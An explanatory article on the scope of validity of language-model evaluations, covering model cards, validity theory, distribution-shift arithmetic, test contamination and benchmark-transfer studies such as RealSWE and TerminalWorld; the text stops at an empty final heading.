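# Scope of validity for language-model evaluations: documenting the domains and use cases in which a model was trained or assessed

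## What the scope of an evaluation is

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. An evaluation is a set of tasks for the model with a method for grading its replies. It covers only the subjects, kinds of question, languages and input lengths that its designers choose. The *scope of validity* of a result is the range of domains, tasks, languages, users and settings for which the result is good evidence. For example, a high score on English exam questions is good evidence of how well a model answers such questions, but showing that it can advise a patient in Portuguese requires separate evidence. Developers can record the scope of their tests in a model card, a short structured document about a model.

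### How developers train and test a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean a large body of data, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the model processes this data and gradually gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). For example, the Swiss research institutions behind Apertus, an openly documented family of models, trained its first generation on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, as Xu, Turki and colleagues report in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Developers then refine the model in post-training by giving it examples of good answers, rewarding it for desirable outputs and penalising it for poor ones.

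A finished product combines the model with a chat window and perhaps some filters and a web search, and often a different company builds it. For example, a shop's support chatbot may well run on a large AI developer's model. A company that builds on someone else's model is called a downstream provider. A general-purpose model is one that its developer offers for many tasks so that others can build on it.

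To find out how good a model is, developers mostly use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. One of the best known, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects, among them elementary mathematics, US history and law. In the version that *Position* (2026) describes, the model writes out its choice and a program checks whether that text exactly matches the answer key. The score is then a simple fraction:

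score = number of correct answers ÷ number of questions

With 820 right answers out of 1,000, the model scores 82%.

Longer answers need a different kind of grading, because two good answers can have almost no sentences in common. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical course, uses simple matching for test questions but scores extended answers on coverage, factual reliability and structure. Evaluators often have a second language model grade such answers using a written marking scheme. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union advise checking the grading model against human graders on a sample of answers. The choice of grading model, like the choice of questions, is part of the test conditions.

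A percentage score on a benchmark can mean two things. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of the latter must allow for chance in which questions ended up in the test. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. Researchers tend to claim much more. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they mostly report a good result on mathematics problems as if it were mathematical ability.

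### Domains, tasks and use cases

A *domain* is a field of application or a kind of text, such as medicine, law or customer support. Researchers use the word both for where text comes from and for what it is about. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) uses both senses within a few lines, describing one test collection as having "domains" such as books, Reddit posts and computer code, and MMLU as having "domains" such as the humanities and the social sciences. Readers therefore need to know which sense is meant when a model is reported to do well "across domains".

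A *task* is what the model has to do, such as translate, summarise or pick an option. A *use case* is narrower because it also specifies the users and the setting. In medicine, picking the right answer in a licensing exam, summarising a hospital stay for the family doctor and answering a worried parent at night are different use cases, and the last has very little in common with the first.

Benchmark names are rarely this specific. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that takes a use case described in ordinary words and looks for matching test items in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. They point out that a "poetry" benchmark may contain no haiku. When they changed a search from programming in Python to programming in Go, the number of available items dropped sharply. A score for "programming" may therefore mostly measure performance in Python.

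### Four kinds of scope

In an invented example, a developer trains a model on web text in fifty languages, then tests it on English exam questions, some of them medical. The model gets 88% right. The developer recommends it for customer support, and the terms of use forbid fraud, weapons work and a few other harmful uses. A clinic in Lisbon then adds the model to its website as a chat window where patients can ask about their symptoms.

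The *scope of training* is what the training data covered. Here it includes Portuguese and almost certainly health, since people write about their ailments all over the web. So the model can probably write fluent Portuguese about a rash, but nobody has checked whether what it writes is correct.

The *scope of assessment* is what was actually checked. The 88% was measured on exam questions in English, asked one at a time, with the right answer always among the options.

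The *scope of intended use* is what the developer recommends the model for, in this case customer support. The developer did not test customer support either. A developer can recommend a use without enough evidence to support it, and readers can easily take "intended for" to mean "tested on".

Finally, the *scope of permitted use* is what the terms allow. The terms do not mention medical advice, so the clinic breaks no rule. This permission is a legal matter between the clinic and the developer and does not affect how well the model handles a patient.

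So the clinic's use is permitted, and the training data probably covers it to some extent, but the use is neither intended nor tested. The chatbot might still give good advice, but the clinic cannot tell from the 88%.

Real products have the same gaps. Meta's model card for its Llama 4 models of April 2025, which also appears on NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* page, gives different boundaries for training, supported use and assessment. Pre-training covered 200 languages. Meta supports 12 of them and lists use in any other language as out of scope. The benchmark table for the post-trained models has only one multilingual entry, a set of mathematics problems, with a single score averaged across languages. A company building a product for Tagalog speakers would therefore see that Tagalog is supported but find no separate score for it.

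The range of permitted uses is wider still. Meta confirms on its developer site that developers may adapt Llama models to unsupported languages through further training if they comply with the licence and the acceptable use policy. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* restricts uses based on harm and legality, regardless of whether anyone has tested the model for them. It prohibits fraud and the operation of critical infrastructure, for example.

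Outsiders often cannot establish the scope of a model's training. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades AI developers on disclosure, lists Meta's data sources as "not disclosed" because Meta does not name the specific public datasets. For Apertus, by contrast, Xu and colleagues publish a list of every training dataset with its version and licence.

### What a scope statement can cover

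The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to specify what a test covers and acknowledge what it leaves out. This is hard to do in general terms and much easier one dimension at a time. The table compares the invented developer's test with the clinic's use.

| Dimension | The developer's test | The clinic's use |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Exam subjects, some medical | Everyday primary care |
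| Task | Pick one of four options | Advise on symptoms, spot an emergency |
| Language | English | Portuguese |
| Input type and length | A paragraph of text | Text and photographs, sometimes pages of medical history |
| User group | No users; exam writers wrote the questions | Patients, some of them elderly or frightened |
| Single or repeated exchange | One question, one answer | A conversation over many messages |
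| Tools and prompting | Five sample questions in the prompt, no tools | The clinic's own instructions and a search of its website |
| Model version and date | The March version | Whatever version the supplier runs in November |

Vague claims about scope are most misleading when they concern language. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) note in *EvalCards* that a claim of multilingual support does not establish which languages were tested, and they want reports to list them. Their sample report for a small open model lists only English. Performance can differ greatly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

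A model may accept inputs that its developer has not tested. Llama 4 Scout accepts up to 10 million tokens, but the long-context results in NVIDIA's copy of the model card come from translation between English and one other language, with half or all of a book in the prompt. Meta is more explicit about images. It tested image understanding with up to five images and tells developers who want to use more to do additional testing themselves. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the model card, gives an example of a briefly stated input limit: "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".

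For user groups, Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to list the factors that probably affect performance and the factors they measured, and to explain any differences between the two lists. For example, skin type matters for face detection, but a developer may have no test photographs labeled by skin type. A scope statement should mention that gap, even though the developer has no result to report.

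Prompting and settings can change a score more than a layperson would expect. Apertus 1.5 has an optional thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Xu and colleagues report that turning it on raised the smaller model's mathematical reasoning results by up to 20 points, so a mathematics score for that model means little unless the reader knows which mode produced it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants evaluators to record which company served the model, because the capabilities of nominally the same model can differ materially between providers.

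The scope of an evaluation also includes the version of the model tested. Mitchell and colleagues compared the first and fifth releases of a classifier that rates how toxic a comment is. The first performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth performed much more evenly, so a test of either release would have misled someone using the other. Even within a single release, the format tested may differ from the format used. Meta distributes compressed copies of Llama 4 that need less hardware, but it ran all its reported tests on the uncompressed models.

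### Who relies on a scope statement

A downstream provider, such as a firm building a clinic's chatbot, is usually the first to need a statement of an evaluation's scope. The firm has to choose a model and decide which tests it must still run itself. If it knows that the developer tested the model only on English exam questions, it can spend its money on testing Portuguese conversations.

The clinic, as the buyer, decides whether to sign the contract and what evidence to demand beforehand. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. The US government is also a buyer, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation during federal procurement.

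A regulator has to judge whether the evidence supports a company's claims about its product and, if not, whether to step in. The patients, who had no part in choosing the model, have to decide how far to trust its answers and whether to complain about a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that people affected by a model, like these patients, could use its model card to pursue remedies. This is probably the least common use of a model card, but a patient harmed by the chatbot would have good reason to ask whether anyone had tested it for medical advice.

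### Why general-purpose models make the statement harder to write

Documenting scope used to be more manageable, as the toxicity classifier shows. It takes a comment and returns the likelihood that people will find it toxic. In the sample card that Mitchell and colleagues wrote for it, the intended uses include helping human moderators and giving feedback to people who write comments. The card excludes fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals. The form of the input and output never varies, so the open questions are mainly about whose comments and which words the evaluation covers. Even so, according to the card, the test sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments.

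A general-purpose model has no such fixed task. Twenty domains, ten tasks and twelve languages make 2,400 combinations, even before counting differences in users, input length or tools. Nobody tests them all, and existing benchmarks cover them unevenly. Diddee and colleagues had a language model judge the top 20 test items that their tool found for each search. For subjects such as law or marketing, 89% of the items were at least partly relevant. For concrete applications, such as studying for a US college entrance exam, the share was 56%, and it fell faster as they asked for more items. They tentatively attribute the difference to a shortage of relevant items, though some of it may come from items the tool missed. If they are right, test material is scarcest for concrete applications, which buyers most want to know about.

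The developer also does not know how the model will be used, because other companies invent uses after release. In Llama 4's model card, Meta describes the intended use broadly, as "commercial and research use in multiple languages", and acknowledges that testing "has not covered, nor could it cover, all scenarios". It leaves testing for a specific application to whoever builds it.

A developer or evaluator can still describe the tests precisely and claim no more than they support. *DSL-Bench* (2026), for example, evaluates how well models write code in 18 specialised programming languages. It lists the hardware and online services that ran the models, and notes that the selection leaves out some leading commercial models. It also separates the prompting experiments, which covered all 18 languages, from two other techniques that the researchers tried on only five. It states that the results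 describe the chosen configurations, not the upper limit of what current models can do.

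## Why a score holds only for the conditions tested

Psychologists and educators faced the problem of scope long before anyone tested a language model. A school might use a reading test to find ten-year-olds who need extra help, and an employer might then give the same test, marked the same way, to adults applying for office jobs. Evidence that the test identifies struggling pupils does not show that it identifies good office workers. Specialists in testing concluded from such cases that evidence supporting one use of a test does not automatically support another, and researchers have since applied this principle to AI.

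### What a validity argument covers

In testing, *validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of a score, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and not another. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this passage to AI.

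Samuel Messick and Michael Kane later worked this principle out in detail, and Reynolds (2026) summarises their views in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Messick treated validity as a judgement about what scores mean and how people use them. Evidence for that judgement can come from the content of the test, how test-takers arrive at their answers, how the scores relate to each other and to outside measures, and what happens when people act on the scores. Kane's approach is to write out the argument as a series of inferences, each with its own assumptions, and to demand more evidence for more ambitious claims.

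For the Lisbon clinic in the previous section, the argument would be roughly that the model got 88% of the exam questions right, so it would do about as well on similar questions, and therefore it has medical knowledge, can apply that knowledge in a Portuguese conversation, and gives advice that patients can safely follow. The 88% is good evidence for the first inference and weaker evidence for each later one.

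Even good evidence for every step may not support the whole argument. Reynolds shows this with an invented example from legal research. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text. Separately, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos drafted by a tool that searches a legal database. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable, because the model's test involved no searching and the lawyers were looking for fabricated citations rather than missing rulings. If the tool's search misses a decisive court ruling in one request out of five, a fifth of the memos are seriously defective even though both figures are correct.

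*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts the focus on interpretation and use with two rival accounts. Denny Borsboom and colleagues hold that a test is valid if the ability really exists and causes the differences in scores. Cronbach and Meehl defined an ability by its expected relations to other abilities and measurements. The 2026 paper favours their account because it does not require anyone to believe that "reasoning" really exists inside a language model. The clinic need not settle this dispute because, as Reynolds points out, even solid proof that a model has some ability would not show how a product built on it performs with real users.

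### From psychological tests to AI benchmarks

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these ideas to computer science. They distinguish a *construct*, which cannot be observed directly, from its *operationalisation*, the observable quantity used in its place. One of their examples is software that US healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra care. It is supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicts their future costs because there are records of costs but not of needs. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose research Jacobs and Wallach cite, found that Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients chosen were Black. A model like this could choose the wrong patients even if it predicted costs perfectly.

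Exam accuracy is a similar proxy for medical competence. Jacobs and Wallach also separate validity from *reliability*, whether repeating a measurement gives a similar result. One respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness and 96 the next year, which makes the measure hard to trust for any purpose. A language model that scores 88% on an exam every time passes this check, but its score can still be a poor measure of medical competence.

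*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticizes benchmarks that researchers present as measures of general ability. Its title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, a room for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

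GLUE, an influential benchmark made up of English tasks, was meant to measure general language understanding. Its creators started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing problems and complicated formats. Most of the final tasks used pairs of sentences. ImageNet, an influential benchmark made up of labelled photographs, was meant to cover the visual world, but 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and about 1% from China.

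Newer benchmarks cover far more subjects than GLUE did, so some of these details are out of date, but the argument about selection still holds. A larger benchmark is still a collection of whatever was available unless someone chose its items to represent a defined population of tasks. Raji and colleagues therefore don't recommend just adding more tasks. They accept that benchmarks are useful and want them to measure concrete tasks in a stated context. They also quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff on why averaging across tasks can mislead: 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more.

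### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim someone wants to make. Suppose a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Someone might conclude that it can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The first claim is about a *criterion*, something an evaluator can measure directly, and does not go far beyond the evidence. The second is about a *construct*, which can't be measured directly, and needs much more support. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, turns the framework into three questions: what is the claim, what did the test measure, and what evidence connects the two?

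The framework distinguishes five main kinds of validity, two of which have subdivisions. The table applies each to the clinic and the exam score.

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | What the clinic would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the test covers everything relevant | Do the questions include the everyday complaints that patients bring? |
| Criterion | Whether scores agree with an accepted outside standard | Do models with higher exam scores give advice that doctors rate more highly? |
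| Criterion: predictive | Whether scores predict later results | Does the exam score predict how many emergencies the chatbot will recognise next year? |
| Criterion: concurrent | Whether scores agree with an established test under the same conditions | Does the exam rank models as an accepted clinical assessment does? |
| Construct | Whether the test measures the intended ability and nothing else | Does the exam measure medical judgement or mostly memory for facts? |
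| Construct: structural | Whether the test reflects the parts of the ability | Does it cover both asking about symptoms and judging their urgency? |
| Construct: convergent | Whether scores agree with other measures of the same ability | Do models that do well here also do well on other tests of medical judgement? |
| Construct: discriminant | Whether scores differ from measures of other abilities | Could a model do well just by being good at multiple-choice questions? |
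| External | Whether results hold in other settings | Would the model do as well in Portuguese, with photographs, over many messages? |
| Consequential | What happens when people rely on the test | If clinics buy on exam scores, will developers neglect conversation? |

How much each kind of validity matters depends on how far the claim goes beyond what was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as an example. If the claim is only that a model answers such questions accurately, the main concerns are whether GPQA covers those subjects properly and whether the result holds for other question sets. Experts wrote the questions, which helps with coverage, but GPQA's creators did not compare results with those on other science tests.

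A claim about answering scientific questions in general also requires criterion validity, such as a correlation with real graduate exams, which the GPQA paper does not provide. For a claim about general reasoning, evaluators need all five kinds of validity, including evidence that GPQA scores reflect reasoning and not memorised knowledge, which remains unclear. The same score of 88% or 60% can therefore be poor evidence of general reasoning but still be good evidence for a narrower claim.

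Evaluations are often weakest on external validity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous AI behaviour and rated none of them high on it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every trial include what is in effect a scope statement, specifying the people, tasks, organisational setting and AI system for which its findings should hold, and what further evidence would be needed to extend them.

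### How an average changes with the mix of inputs

Simple arithmetic shows why such a statement matters, even if the test has no other faults. Most benchmark scores are averages over different kinds of input. If a model's accuracy on each kind is *a* and that kind's share of all inputs is *w*, the overall accuracy *P* is

P = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where the shares add up to 1. The accuracies depend on the model, while the shares depend on whoever assembled the test or, in use, on whoever sends the questions.

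In an invented medical test, kind A consists of questions about recognising an illness and kind B of questions about doses of medicine. The model gets 95% of kind A and 60% of kind B right. If 80% of the test questions are of kind A, the score is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 76% + 12% = 88%

A pharmacy installs the model, and its customers ask mostly about doses. With the shares reversed, the result is

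0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 60% = 19% + 48% = 67%

Accuracy falls because the pharmacy gets more of the questions that the model is bad at. The model is the same, and no question has become harder. Researchers call a difference between the inputs in a test and those in use a *distribution shift*. The resulting change in performance, here minus 21 points, is the *evaluation–deployment gap*. With two kinds of input, the size of the gap is the change in the share of one kind multiplied by the difference in accuracy between them: 0.60 × 35 points = 21 points. The gap is therefore zero if the model is equally accurate on both kinds or if the mix stays the same.

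Inputs that the test left out altogether are a bigger problem. Suppose that 30% of real questions are of a kind that nobody tested, such as questions with a photograph of a rash, and that the rest have the same mix as the benchmark. If *u* is the unknown accuracy on the untested kind, then

P = 0.70 × 88% + 0.30 × u = 61.6% + 0.30 × u

Since *u* can be anything from 0% to 100%, overall accuracy can be anything from 61.6% to 91.6%. The range is 30 percentage points wide because 30% of the inputs are untested. A million more test questions of the kinds already tested would make the 88% estimate very precise, but the range would stay just as wide until some photographs were tested.

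### What a reader can work out from a disclosed score

The pharmacy can calculate its expected accuracy of 67% only if the developer publishes the model's accuracy on each kind of question. It also has to know what share of its customers' questions are of each kind, which it can estimate by sorting a few hundred of them.

Suppose the developer publishes only the overall score of 88% and the test's mix of 80% kind A questions and 20% kind B. The model might have got all of kind A and 40% of kind B right, or 85% of kind A and all of kind B, since both average 88%. At the pharmacy, where 80% of questions are kind B, the first model would score 52% and the second 97%, so the pharmacy cannot tell from the published figures whether the model is good enough to use.

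The uncertainty is even greater if the developer does not publish the mix of questions either. A model that answers all 88 questions of kind A correctly and all 12 of kind B wrongly also scores 88%. It would get 20% of the pharmacy's questions right, because 20% of them are of kind A.

For the untested photographs, the pharmacy needs a list of what the test covered. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure coverage. Experts describe who will use the system, what it should be able to do and what a typical request contains, then use these descriptions to derive the groups of cases a test should include. Coverage is roughly the share of those groups with enough examples in the test set. For a chatbot that helps social workers in schools, the groups involve different people, such as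 children, teachers and guardians.

This figure helps find gaps in a test, but it gives every group equal weight. A test that omits one group out of twenty has about 95% coverage, even if that group accounts for a third of real requests. To calculate a range like the one above, a reader therefore needs to know which groups are missing as well as how many.

Buyers may care about different kinds of input, and a developer cannot foresee every way they might want to divide up the results. *Item-level data*, the model's result on each question, would let buyers divide the results themselves. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for such data in its title. Reynolds would let a developer with confidential or copyrighted questions give independent auditors access or publish detailed summaries instead, as long as others can check the developer's claims.

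### When accuracy within a kind changes

The calculation so far assumes that the model is as accurate on each kind of input in use as it was in the test. This is sometimes reasonable, especially when the kinds are narrow and the test questions come from real use, but much less so when a broad label covers different things. For example, "questions about doses" includes exam questions that give the patient's age, weight and other medicines, as well as questions from pharmacy customers, who may give none of these details.

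If accuracy in use falls to 90% on kind A and 50% on kind B, the pharmacy gets 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 50% = 58%, not 67%. The total gap of 30 points then has two parts: 21 points from the different mix and 9 from lower accuracy within the kinds. In symbols, with *b* for a kind's share of the benchmark, *w* for its share of real use, *a* for accuracy in the test and *a′* for accuracy in use,

gap = sum of (w − b) × a + sum of w × (a′ − a)

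A reader can calculate the first sum from published results and a sample of real requests. To calculate the second sum, the reader needs new measurements taken under the conditions of use, like those in a medical trial described in the next section.

Apparently trivial changes to a question can affect accuracy even when the kind of task stays the same. According to studies cited in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can drastically change a model's score. A steady average is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. Reynolds reports an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven percentage points on average, but the overall average moved by less than one point because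 gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. A buyer whose customers mostly ask the questions that got worse would notice a drop that is not reflected in the average.

### Thin training data and leaked test questions

A score's scope depends partly on the model's training. During pre-training, a model gets a lot of practice in languages and subjects with plenty of text, but where there is little text it depends on whatever it can carry over from elsewhere. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training data to its performance, originally described accuracy on text from the same distribution as the training data. They do not guarantee the same accuracy on other kinds of text.

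The gap between US and Ethiopian culture in the previous section fits this explanation but cannot prove it. Sparse training data also does not guarantee failure. A model can learn about rashes mainly from English text and still explain them well in Portuguese. Evaluators have to measure how much carries over, and a description of the training data helps them decide what to test first. If a clinic knows that a model was trained on very little European Portuguese, it can spend more of its budget on testing the model in that variety.

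Training data can make a score too high. Benchmark questions are often public, so they can end up in the text that developers collect for training. Researchers call this *contamination*, or test leakage. A model that has memorised the answer to a question can get it right even if it couldn't answer a new question of the same difficulty.

For example, suppose that a model can answer 60% of new questions but has memorised the answers to 20% of the test. Its score is

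0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 60% = 20% + 48% = 68%

The extra 8 points disappear in use because leaked questions make up a fifth of the test but almost none of the questions people actually ask. If the developer identifies the leaked questions and reports the score on the rest separately, a reader can see that the model answers 60% of new questions correctly. Otherwise, the reader cannot tell this model from one that answers 68% of new questions correctly. Checking for leakage removes this error but not the others.

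### Whether a common ability extends the scope

Limiting a score to the conditions tested may seem too strict for modern models. People who do well in physics usually do well in chemistry too, and psychologists explain such patterns partly by a general factor of intelligence. If capable language models also have a general ability underlying their skills, high scores in twenty domains would be good evidence of how a model performs in a twenty-first, and the worst cases calculated above would almost never occur.

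*AI Cartography* (2026) expresses the disagreement as two statistical models. In one, every benchmark measures a separate ability, unrelated to all the others. The paper calls this the naive assumption of many leaderboards. In the other, a single general ability accounts for everything that the benchmarks have in common:

result of a model on a question = weight of the question × general ability of the model + remainder

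The evidence clearly shows that language models' abilities are at least partly related. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks, and that every benchmark was strongly related to that factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) put the figure at almost 70% for a different dataset, in which up to three factors stood out from chance. Reynolds cites a similar general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. Salaudeen and colleagues note that better training methods that raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to help on new real-world tasks.

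These results make a benchmark more informative than its questions alone would suggest, but they concern differences between models. A general factor shows that models which do better on one test tend to do better on another, but a model can still do much worse on one test than on the other. Suppose that three models score 75%, 85% and 95% on questions of kind A and 40%, 50% and 60% on questions of kind B. The correlation is perfect and one factor explains all the differences between the models, yet the best model still scores 35 points lower on kind B. Somebody with these scores could predict a fourth model's score on kind B from its score on kind A, but only because several models had already been tested on both.

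It is also unclear what the general factor is. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* finds that it may largely reflect model size, since bigger models do better at nearly everything. When the thesis accounts for size separately, the dominant factor disappears. The resulting estimates of ability also predict scores on withheld tests better than an existing method based on scaling laws does. This supports the objection by showing that some results carry over to other tests. However, the withheld tests were also benchmark tasks, and predicting one benchmark from others is probably easier than predicting what happens in a pharmacy.

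The pattern is also uneven. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all the correlations among six major benchmarks were positive, but the one between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge was almost zero, at 0.04. Reynolds reports an analysis by Krakauer in which the main factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer calls the analysis preliminary, and it used just four benchmarks. Still, a buyer in 2026 should be careful about relying on a pattern found in 2024 models.

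Adding more domains to a benchmark does not settle whether a score holds beyond the conditions tested. Reynolds explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well with the hypothesis that they are "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Examining more emeralds before that date cannot show which hypothesis is right. Similarly, good results in law, mathematics and programming fit both "this model has a general ability" and "this model is good at short, self-contained written questions", and so would good results on a history test in the same format. To tell these apart, evaluators have to change the format, for example by giving the model a long conversation or a database to search.

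To support the objection convincingly, researchers would have to test many separately developed models on both the benchmarks and the real task. The benchmark scores would have to predict each model's accuracy on the task, not just its rank, including for new models and at other workplaces. Testing one model on thousands of customer questions cannot show this, because its benchmark score is the same for every question. The experiments on transfer between tasks described in the next section are a step toward such evidence.

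The pharmacy can reasonably use general scores to choose three or four models to try. To estimate how many dose questions each one will get right, it should test them on a sample of its own customers' questions. Reynolds points out that this test can justify a decision by itself, even if nobody ever establishes whether the model has general medical ability.

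## Experiments that change the task or add a user

Some experiments keep the model the same and change the questions, as a pharmacy does when it tries a model on its own customers' questions. Researchers have done this on a larger scale, often with programming tasks, and the change in score shows how much the original result depended on the test conditions. Other experiments add a person, who has to explain the problem to the model and then decide what to do with the reply.

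### Coding requests in users' own words

Some of the best-known coding benchmarks belong to a family called SWE-bench. Each task comes from a real problem that someone reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the report and the project's code and has to write a fix, which is then tested automatically. GitHub reports tend to be thorough, often describing what went wrong, how to reproduce it, which software versions the person uses and what should have happened instead.

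Requests that people type to a coding assistant are usually much briefer than benchmark reports. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 such requests and found that 88% gave only the problem, sometimes with a small addition such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark reports were that bare. The study then used a language model to rewrite the reports for 381 SWE-bench tasks in the casual style of users, cutting them down to the problem with or without such additions. The code, the tests and the mix of tasks stayed the same, so any drop in score had to come from lower accuracy on the same tasks.

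All seven models solved fewer tasks, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The best, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and the weakest, MiniMax M3, from 34.1% to 30.1%. The ranking changed only in the middle, where four models had started within two points of each other. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus. Its new half-point lead is too small to show that it is better, but a buyer who chose Qwen3.7 Plus over it because of the original ranking would have paid 16.1 cents per task instead of 6.5 for no visible benefit.

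To find out what caused the drop, Kim and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time for four of the models. Casual wording made no significant difference when all the information was left in. For bug reports, taking out the steps to reproduce the problem, the software versions and the miscellaneous details lowered scores by only 1.8 points altogether. Taking out the description of what should have happened lowered them by another 8 points. So the original scores carried over well to informal requests, even fairly short ones, as long as the user said what the program was supposed to do, which very few users did.

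The drop may partly reflect requests that nobody could satisfy reliably. If a user does not say what should happen, several repairs may be reasonable, and the tests may accept only one. A good programmer would ask what the user wanted, but the models in this experiment got a single message and could not ask. Real users also give slightly more information than the rewritten benchmark does, since about one request in eight contains more than the bare problem. The experiment left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which might be better at guessing what a user wants.

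### Two terminal benchmarks that disagree

*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changed the underlying work as well as the wording of the request. It tests how well models operate a terminal, the window in which programmers control a computer by typing commands. Experts wrote the tasks in the established test, Terminal-Bench. *TerminalWorld* started from 80,870 recordings of terminal sessions that people had shared online, and used language models to turn the suitable ones into 1,530 tasks with automatic tests. The researchers checked 200 of these tasks by hand and gave them to eight leading models from spring 2026.

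The models solved between 49.0% and 62.5% of the 200 tasks, compared with 57.0% to 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.20, on a scale where 1 means the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. Chu and colleagues conclude that success on expert-written challenges only weakly predicts success on ordinary terminal work.

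The figure of 0.20 is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from eight models. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation *r* from *n* cases is to convert it to another scale first:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) = 0.20, with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3) = 0.45

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.59 to 0.79. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderately negative to a strong positive relation between the two benchmarks.

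The models were also too similar to reveal much of a relation. Seven of the eight scored between 49.0% and 57.5% on the new tasks. With 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so much of the order among those seven could be due to chance. Including some small, weak models would probably have raised the correlation considerably.

The software that connects a model to the terminal is a further complication. Chu and colleagues ran all eight models with the same agent program but took the Terminal-Bench scores from official reports. The choice of program affects scores. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 62.5% of the tasks with one program and 45.0% with another, though technical failures before the model could start explain more than half of that difference.

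Some individual results are still hard to attribute to chance. GPT-5.5 led the open model Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench, almost 83% to 66.7%, but trailed it on the new tasks, 53.5% to 57.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 did well on both.

The content of the tasks plausibly explains this. Of the 1,280 different commands in the recorded sessions, 91% never occur in Terminal-Bench. In more than half of the failed attempts, the model never tried a specialised tool that the reference solution used. One model spent 56 rounds assembling a file by hand in DjVu, a format for scanned documents, although two programs for the job were already installed.

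*TerminalWorld* also does not fully represent real work. Most of the recordings are demonstrations that people planned in advance, and the researchers excluded anything involving Windows or a full-screen text editor. The models had no internet access, which most programmers rely on.

### Training a model for one benchmark

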